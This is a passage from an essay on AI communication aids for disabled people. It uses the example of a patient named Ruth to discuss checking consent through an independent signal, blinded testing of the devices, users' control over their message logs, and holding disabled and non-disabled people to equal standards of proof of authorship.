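For consent to an operation, confirmation through an independent channel is better. With the device switched off, a nurse could ask Ruth to look left for yes, right for no and up for something else. The nurse should ask both whether she wants the operation and whether she would rather not have it, in case she is agreeing with everything. This method checks only the points the nurse asks about, and it can't be used with someone who has no reliable signal.

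Blinded checks can show whether a system usually conveys what its user means. Elleseff recommends an independent evaluator, repeated trials and success criteria that everyone knows in advance. Some of the most useful tests don't require a disabled person. A manufacturer can run a device with no input, or with a false profile, and see what it produces. Ralf Schlosser argues that people who promote assisted spelling methods bear the burden of proof, and the same should apply to companies that sell AI communication aids. They can test a product once before selling it, which is fairer than leaving each user to discover its faults and prove their own authorship.

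### Privacy and equal treatment

Most people can talk without leaving a transcript. A log of everything Ruth says would include her jokes, quarrels and complaints about her care home's staff, and she might stop complaining if the staff could read it. Weinberg went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour for much the same reason. AssistiveWare warns that a model trained on someone's messages may reveal those messages at the wrong moment.

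Ruth should therefore control her log, store it on her own device and be able to delete it. For many purposes, the device only needs to record how much of a message she typed, not the message itself. She would have less evidence if a dispute arose later, but that should be her decision.

It would also be unfair to demand proof only from disabled people. *Did AI write that speech?* (Fanning, 2026) reports that "countless" New York lawmakers use AI to draft speeches, and that a bill introduced in September would make them disclose it. Nobody proposes to test whether they understood what they read out. If a patient without a disability has a chatbot complete a consent form, the surgeon has as much reason to check that patient's answers as Ruth's. Neither patient should have to prove anything when sending a birthday greeting.

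The same check can still burden one person much more than another. A patient who can speak confirms a decision in a few seconds, while Ruth may need several minutes and someone who knows her signals. A hospital that needs her consent should book a longer appointment and pay for that person to attend.
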